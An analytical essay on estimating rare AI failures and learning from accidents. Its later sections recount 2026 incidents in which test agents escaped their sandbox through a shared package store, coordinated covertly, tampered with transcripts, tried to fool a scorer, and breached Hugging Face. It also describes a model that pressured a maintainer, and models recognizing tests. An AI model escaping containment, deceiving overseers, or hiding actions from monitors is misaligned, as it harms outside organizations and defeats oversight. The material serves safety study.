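Testing only one answer per request can miss rare harmful answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small or medium-sized open models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 varied answers to each, it produced at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

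Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues changed the model to make harmful answers more common and then corrected for the change. If *p* is the original model's probability of giving an answer and *q* is the altered model's, then

$$\text{estimated risk} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where *k* is the number of sampled answers and *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure. This let them estimate risks of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that rewording a request innocently could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the next.

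Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. They find the prompts with the worst results, generate similar ones, keep the worst of those, and multiply the probabilities of the steps. Three steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each would give 1 in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations. The method requires no access to a model's internals, so they could include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the failure they measured in those two models was excessively long answers, which waste money. Their probabilities also apply to artificial prompts, and they warn against treating these as failure rates in real use.

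OpenAI tests new models under more realistic conditions by using them to replay recent conversations before release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes this as a supplement to evaluations and adversarial testing. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), the method predicted how often models would produce forbidden content more accurately than a set of deliberately difficult prompts did in six of nine categories, but overall it did no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. According to The Daily Pac's blog post *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), the method cannot measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Such behavior could still occur almost 5,000 times in a billion messages.

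Together these methods are good evidence that developers can estimate some rare failures. Most of them require someone to define the failure in advance, so that a program can recognize it. Replaying conversations is less limited, because OpenAI also checks the new answers for new kinds of failure. The Daily Pac reports that the method has exposed gaps in traditional evaluations. But it can find only the failures that the replayed conversations provoke, so it could still miss a danger that arises from a new kind of use.

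### Waiting and preparing

The *delay fallacy* is Hendrycks's term for putting off action until more evidence arrives. Waiting is often sensible when tails are thin, because each new observation improves the estimate and no single event can do much damage. When tails are long, most new observations are ordinary events that provide no information about the extremes, and the disaster may happen before anyone has prepared. Governments that put off stockpiling protective equipment ended up competing for it when COVID-19 arrived.

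*What's Hard About Long Tails?* (Wentworth, 2020) describes a fire insurer that fixes problems as they arise. Within a few years it eliminates the fires that happened about once a year, and within a few decades those that happened about once a decade. It has then prevented 95% of fires, but it can still expect to go bankrupt, and it no longer has the medium-sized fires that served as warnings. Wentworth assumes that the worst fires are so large that the expected loss is infinite, which no real insurer faces. The restaurant chain is a milder case, since preventing the cheapest 95% of its fires would reduce its total fire losses by only about 45%.

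Delay is a fallacy only while the danger continues. A developer that releases a model and postpones the safeguards is exposed the whole time, whereas nobody can use the model if the developer postpones its release to investigate. Acting quickly can also be a mistake. Hendrycks himself cites the view of many experts that rushing to cool the planet by spraying sulfur particles into the atmosphere would be unwise.

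Precautions that work can also look wasteful, which Hendrycks calls the *preparedness paradox*. If an epidemiologist predicts many deaths, people may respond by staying at home and washing their hands, and the low death toll then makes the prediction look foolish. Safety budgets are vulnerable to this because nothing happens in the years when a safeguard works best.

The paradox doesn't prove that a precaution worked, because most years pass without an accident even when a safeguard is useless. A company has to look for traces that an effective safeguard would leave. A cutoff switch on a fryer can record each time it stopped the oil from overheating, and a developer can record each dangerous request that a filter blocked. A safeguard against something that has never been attempted may leave no traces, but the company can test it with staged attempts, the way fire drills test evacuation plans.

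### Risk of ruin

Hendrycks uses *risk of ruin* for a chance of permanently destroying the whole system. Unlike an ordinary large loss, ruin is irreversible. The lottery with a 0.1% chance of losing has a favorable average result, but suppose that losing $10,000 would bankrupt the player and prevent them from ever playing again. Someone who plays every day has a 31% chance of going bankrupt within a year and 97% within ten years. The favorable average describes a large group of people who each play once and is a bad guide for one person who keeps playing. A civilization that keeps taking small risks of extinction is in the same position as that one person.

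A common objection to this argument is that it would have us ban almost every new technology. Almost any new technology has some tiny chance of destroying civilization, if only through a chain of events that nobody can rule out, and if ruin counts as infinitely bad, that chance outweighs any benefit. But a ban might also lead to ruin, because we might have needed one of the banned technologies to stop a pandemic. The argument therefore counts against both allowing and banning new technologies, so it can't help us choose between them.

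The best reply is to set a maximum acceptable probability of ruin instead of treating ruin as infinitely bad. Hendrycks's own target for existential catastrophe, below 0.01% per century, allows a small chance. People can then compare one risk of ruin with another. If releasing a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin but lowers the chance of ruin from pandemics by 1 in 2,000, concern about ruin is a reason to release it. A second limit is to apply the argument only where someone can describe how the harm would spread to everyone, as it could from an engineered virus or an AI system that copies itself, but not from a faulty bridge.

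This answers the objection, but comparing risks requires estimates of small probabilities, which are the hardest to obtain. Suppose the world's developers release 20 frontier models a year, or 2,000 in a century. If releases alone used up the whole risk budget of 0.01%, each could carry at most a 1 in 20 million chance of ruin. By the rule of three, a clean record would show this only after 60 million releases. A track record therefore cannot justify a release on these terms, and any justification has to come from what people know about the model and its limits.

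### Testing the practical advice

Hendrycks offers several ways to prepare for events that nobody has foreseen. One is *horizon scanning*, in which an organization looks for threats before they arrive, and he suggests that AI simulations could help. He gives no evidence that it works. An organization could test it by listing the threats it foresees each year and later checking how many of its actual surprises were on the list. If few were, managers would have reason to rely less on the list and more on general preparations, which Hendrycks calls "plan to plan." This means deciding in advance who will meet in a crisis and how they will choose a response.

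Red teaming has a clearer benefit, because once testers have found a dangerous failure, developers know it is possible and can start to measure and repair it. But Eshra and colleagues point out that red teams show where and how a model fails, not how likely the failure is. Red teams choose prompts that they expect to cause trouble, so a 10% success rate does not mean that ordinary users will cause harm 10% of the time. A failed attempt doesn't prove much either, since the next attacker may try something the testers didn't think of.

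Hendrycks also recommends demanding evidence of safety instead of evidence of danger. He paraphrases Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, who observed that nobody should need evidence that a gun is loaded to refuse to play Russian roulette. Before both shuttle accidents, NASA's managers demanded evidence of danger instead. The rule is easy to follow in Russian roulette, because a person loses nothing by refusing and anyone can look in the chamber. For an AI model, refusing may be expensive, and Hendrycks admits that evidence of safety "might be impossible to find."

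When failures are recoverable, a developer can gather evidence gradually by limiting early use. If each new stage has ten times as many uses as all the clean ones before it, the rule of three allows for up to about 30 failures in that stage, however long the clean record is. If each stage only doubles the total, the limit is about three. Gradual expansion is a good way to learn about bad refunds or offensive answers, provided that somebody notices them. It doesn't protect against ruin, because the developer couldn't recover from the first failure.

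## Learning from accidents when the worst accident cannot be repeated

A developer that expands a release in stages relies on surviving its mistakes so that it can learn from them. Aviation became safe in much the same way, as investigators studied crashes and the industry changed its designs, training and rules. The worst kind of AI accident might leave nobody alive to investigate it.

### The first critical try

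The objection has three steps:

1. Hazardous industries became safe by investigating accidents and correcting what they found.
2. The worst AI accident might leave no investigators and no second attempt.
3. So we cannot trust methods that became reliable through feedback to prevent that accident.

The best-known statement of this problem is a 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, publishes in a later edition. He writes that we have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI system so capable that it would kill everybody if it were misaligned. People can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand, but they can't learn from an error that kills them. He thinks people would work out which ideas succeed if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

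He also gives reasons why lessons from weaker systems may not carry over. Developers have to train a system while it is too weak to do great harm, then hope that its good behavior lasts in very different conditions. Some problems may appear only at dangerous levels of ability, and others may return after seeming to be fixed. One such problem is a system that makes itself look more aligned than it is. If we guess that this problem appears about as early as the average one, around half of the alignment problems of very advanced AI will first appear later. Researchers could provoke late problems early, in a laboratory, but he points out that they would have to foresee the right problems, produce them, and find solutions that still work later.

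### How much do safety methods depend on accidents?

In aviation, most of the learning from accidents happens in the investigations that follow. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) traces national air accident investigation back to 1915 and explains that investigators ask what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. Evidence from major aviation investigations may be used only to improve safety, not to punish people or sue companies, so staff can speak openly.

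Most investigations, however, concern small events. Airlines and hospitals each carry out hundreds or thousands a year, including investigations of near misses, such as a take-off that a crew abandoned because of a badly written maintenance procedure. Staff in England's National Health Service report over 2 million safety incidents a year, only about 50,000 of which cause moderate harm or worse. An industry can learn from small events like these even if it has never had its worst accident.

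The second step covers fewer accidents than it seems to. If AI caused a blackout, a bank collapse or even a terrible epidemic, survivors could still investigate it. It is also unclear which try is the critical one. Yudkowsky's examples of dangerous systems range from one that people have authorized to build molecular machines to one that can treat the people it talks to as "manipulable machinery". A developer could pass one of these points without noticing, and each competitor that catches up would then make its own first try.

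The third step depends on the method, because some accident models need records of past failures and others work from a design:

| Model or method | What it needs from experience | What people can do before any accident |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Failure rates | Draw the tree and look for short cut sets |
| Swiss cheese with nines | How often the layers fail, separately and together | Look for causes that could defeat several layers |
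| High-reliability organization | Near misses and long practice | Rehearse emergencies and let staff stop work |
| Normal accident theory | Very little | Judge complexity and coupling, then simplify |
| STPA | Nothing about the particular system | Carry out the whole analysis |

Carlucci and colleagues considered estimating the probability of losing control of an AI system and concluded that every stage of the calculation fails. Analysts of cyberattacks can use a standard list of attack steps and decades of records. For loss of control, there is no agreed way to divide the event into steps, there are no past catastrophes to count, and tests of what models tend to do are still immature. They therefore turned to STPA and similar methods.

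STPA partly shares the problem. Leveson developed it after studying many accidents, from which she learned what analysts overlook. If an AI system can cause harm in a way that has no counterpart in aircraft or chemical plants, analysts using STPA may not think to ask about it. Still, the third step is a much stronger objection to failure rates than to methods that examine who controls what.

### Bombs and reactor cores

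Nuclear weapon designers have had to prevent accidental detonations without waiting for one to learn from. Some weapons have come close to detonating. In 1961 a B-52 broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a government engineer later concluded that one low-voltage switch had prevented a detonation. In 1968 the United States required the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation to be below 1 in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and below 1 in a million in an accident such as a fire.

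No safety record could confirm such figures, so designers relied on physical arguments. A "strong link" blocks the electrical signal that fires the weapon. A "weak link" is a part the weapon needs to detonate, and heat destroys it early. If the weak link always fails at a lower temperature than the strong link, a fire disables the bomb before the strong link stops blocking the signal. Engineers can heat the two parts in a furnace to test which fails first, without risking a nuclear explosion.

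Reactor engineers have seen a few melted cores, which is too few for a reliable rate. After Three Mile Island, the US nuclear regulator began to study *precursors*, events in which some of the failures needed for core damage had already happened. For each precursor, analysts estimate the chance that it would have gone on to damage the core. Adding these chances and dividing by the years of operation gives an estimated accident rate:

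$$\text{rate} \approx \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{T}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that operators report 20 precursors in 1,000 reactor-years and that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a meltdown. The estimated meltdown rate is then 0.02 / 1,000, or 2 in 100,000 per reactor-year, even if no meltdown has occurred. The weakness of this method is that each probability comes from a model of the remaining failures. Analysts can build that model for a reactor because they know what would have to fail next. If an AI agent escapes from its test environment, nobody can say with similar confidence how likely a far worse outcome was.

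Precursors also help only if the right people hear about them. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly reduced the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and was not damaged. Eighteen months later, the operators at Three Mile Island, who had not heard about the incident, made the same mistake after the same kind of valve stuck open.

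In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first nuclear reactor in layers, counting neutrons as the pile grew. They predicted that it would sustain a chain reaction at about 57 layers, which it did. They could tell from safe measurements how close they were to the dangerous point because they had a theory connecting the two. AI researchers can measure what each model does, but they have no theory for predicting how many models away the critical one is.

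### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This precursor was unusually well documented. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes two accounts published on August 26. OpenAI wrote the first, which is 37 pages long. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote the second, which is 91 pages long.

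In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program using one particular security flaw. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that the flaw is unusable in 30–40% of the programs, so many agents had impossible tasks. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other, but they all installed software from the same internal package store, and they discovered they could leave messages there.

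The account by OpenAI shows how long the problem had been building:

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Agents in training left notes for each other in the store, then used a flaw in it to reach the internet | An internal team noticed, but the messages continued |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to agents using the store as a message board and a way into the network | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
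| July 4–7 | Heavy traffic from agents took the store offline, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access | Closed the known holes and resumed testing |
| July 8–13 | Agents built a new message board, escaped through a different flaw and broke into Hugging Face | Detected none of this at the time |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident | Asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
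| July 19–20 | A new alert led OpenAI to link its agents to the intrusion | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

METR found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to Greenblatt (2026), who summarized the investigation for Redwood, the agents had worked out within four hours how to produce the answer to any of their tasks. They did not simply submit the answers, because they assumed the automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. The attack grew out of an effort to learn how the scorer worked. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never implemented the transcript check the agents were trying to get around.

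OpenAI calls this "an outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. The parts were not rare, even if the combination may be. Impossible tasks had been prompting agents to search since May, and the main model had trained during the weeks when agents could already exchange messages. OpenAI's later review also found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the incident. In one case an agent gained access to the hidden program it was supposed to recreate and was rewarded for copying it.

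The repair on July 5 and 6 resembles the redesign of the shuttle's joints after Challenger. Responders fixed the part that had failed, but not the conditions that drove the agents to look for an exit. People elsewhere in the company had seen the messages between agents, but the leaders of incident response did not know how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. Hindsight makes the signs look clearer than they were, but the decision on June 27 was poor even given what the responders knew at the time, since they had already traced the activity to the test.

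### What the investigators could see

Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analyzed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI set which dates the investigation would cover, and its agreement with the investigators limited their questions to the agents' behavior up to July 13. The questions did not cover the incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its plans for repair. METR saw only one transcript from before July 6.

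OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR says it mentioned every important removal. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth an estimated $400,000. It admits that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this concern affected some of its judgments in drafting, although it stands by its conclusions. Air accident investigators do not have this worry because they do not depend on an airline's invitation.

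The evidence was also less secure than a flight recorder's, because the agents under investigation could alter it. They had changed small parts of about 7% of the transcripts to show a different command from the one they had run. In all the cases METR found, the agents were obviously trying out the technique. METR found no successful deletions, but it could not rule them out, because agents gained control of the computers that held the message board before anyone copied the data for METR.

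The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made errors that METR did not catch for some time, and it often sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model had lied but was not confident it would have noticed a lie. The investigation had the same problem as model grading, where the judge can share the flaws of the model it grades.

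METR and Redwood published within about six weeks of the intrusion and described the limits of their work in detail. The main findings, such as the number of agents and the existence of the message board, rest on several sources and are probably right. The finding that few agents tried to deceive people is less certain because it depends most on the model's judgment.

### Other incidents and two pauses

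Other organizations had similar accidents. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported that in July Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took unsanctioned actions against real people during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. The model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No real-world harm followed. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, according to the news agency Anadolu. OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic have different staff and procedures but discovered similar failures within weeks of each other, which suggests a common cause in how current models behave and how people test them.

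OpenAI shut down the research model behind the July attack and, as Axios reported in August, paused some other training for two weeks. On September 20, another research model got around network filters during training and contacted an outside chatbot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* (2026) reports that an alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. This quick response left time to intervene, but that time was wasted because the automatic kill switch failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

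OpenAI responded by pausing all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. The pause was short. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1, after teams of agents had tried to break out of the new environment and OpenAI had fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI also barred internet access. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood announced that an earlier pilot review had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

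In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. The assessment protocols cover conversations with employees, disputes and publication, which were among the weak points of the August arrangement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two days later, describes its safeguards as defense in depth, from closed test environments during research to monitoring after release.

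### Duties to report

Hugging Face made the intrusion public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. In another case, Tom's Hardware reports, OpenAI took 84 days to tell an Australian government agency that agents had breached one of its websites. A legal duty to report could shorten such delays, and several now exist:

| Law | Deadline for reporting | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
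| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary code of practice says 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

These laws mostly concern accidents that have already done serious harm. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test meant to provoke it. Nobody was injured in the July incident, and the agents were mainly trying to fool a scorer, so lawyers could disagree about whether OpenAI had to report it.

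Companies also have to decide which models their procedures cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with the Californian and European laws in mind, covers models the company has released and, in some cases where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight, models it uses internally. The main model in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Carlucci and colleagues found that developers' public documents name no owner for four tasks, including incident reporting.

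A reporting duty modeled on aviation would include near misses. Developers might have to report every case in which an agent leaves its test environment, even if it does no harm. OpenAI would then have filed a report in May, and another developer could have checked its own package store before July. The difficulty is the number of reports, since OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are reviewing tens of thousands of incidents, according to Tom's Hardware. But the health service receives 2 million reports a year, which shows that such numbers are manageable if staff sort the reports and investigate only some of them in depth.

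### Safety cases before the accident

A safety case is an argument, made before an accident happens, that a system is safe enough. This makes it better suited than an accident investigation to preventing accidents that must not happen even once. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

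The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures. Developers would store transcripts where nobody can change them, attack their own test environments to find weaknesses, automatically pause a run when monitoring raises a serious alert, and stop rewarding models for cheating. Most of these measures respond to something that went wrong in July or September. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not apply to a model once it is in use.

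If OpenAI had written a safety case on July 7, before it resumed testing, it could have truthfully stated that agents had reached the internet through known flaws, and that engineers had blocked those flaws and removed the shared password. The agents got out through another flaw the next day. A good reviewer would have asked what would stop an agent that found an unknown flaw in the store, since containment depended entirely on the store being secure. In its report, OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security objective.

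OpenAI's tests after the incident also showed that the instructions and software around its public products can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym. That is impressive, but a safety case could not rest on it. If a 100-fold reduction had applied evenly to the 700 agents in the attack, seven would still have taken part, and one agent was enough to find Hugging Face passwords and post them for the others.

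Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that the method transfers easily. He explains that engineers first draw a boundary around the system and state the conditions in which it will operate, and usually argue about intended use instead of hostile use. He argues that doing this for a very capable AI quickly raises unsolved scientific questions about how intelligent agents work. The July incident illustrates the difficulty. An agent that reaches the internet has left the conditions that the argument assumed, and it did so by its own actions, whereas an aircraft that leaves its approved conditions wasn't looking for a way out.

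This seems to be a reason to write narrower safety cases rather than abandon them. The claim "No agent in this test can send data outside" is about networks and permissions, which engineers understand, whereas the evidence for "This model would not misuse internet access" has to come from testing the model.

### When models recognize tests

Test results are weaker evidence if a model can tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing. That model is more than a year old, so the figure probably understates what current models can do. OpenAI recommends in its guidelines that developers track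 how often models recognize tests, and halt if the rate passes a set limit.

Suppose a model passes 10,000 safety tests, but recognizes nine out of ten as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 1,000 are informative, so by the rule of three, the highest plausible failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. If the model recognizes every test, the results put no upper limit on the failure rate. A developer that has not measured how often the model recognizes tests cannot tell which case applies.

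When a model recognizes a test, the results can make it look better or worse than it is, depending on its goal. The agents in July recognized the test because they had read the paper describing it, and they behaved far worse than OpenAI's public products do.

Small accidents are similarly limited as evidence about large ones. The events of July support Yudkowsky in one respect, because the message board came back in a new form two days after OpenAI wiped out the first. They also count against the most pessimistic reading of his argument. Agents cooperated without permission, tampered with records and attacked outsiders when their abilities were still limited enough for people to survive, so researchers can now study all three behaviors.

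But researchers saw the attempts that failed or left traces. The agents were also only trying to pass a test, and most made little effort to hide from people. A system that expected to escape human control permanently would have much stronger reasons to hide. Researchers can give a model a fake opportunity to escape and watch what it does. If it takes the opportunity, they have learned something important at little risk. If it doesn't, they cannot easily tell whether it would also refuse a real opportunity or had noticed that this one was fake.
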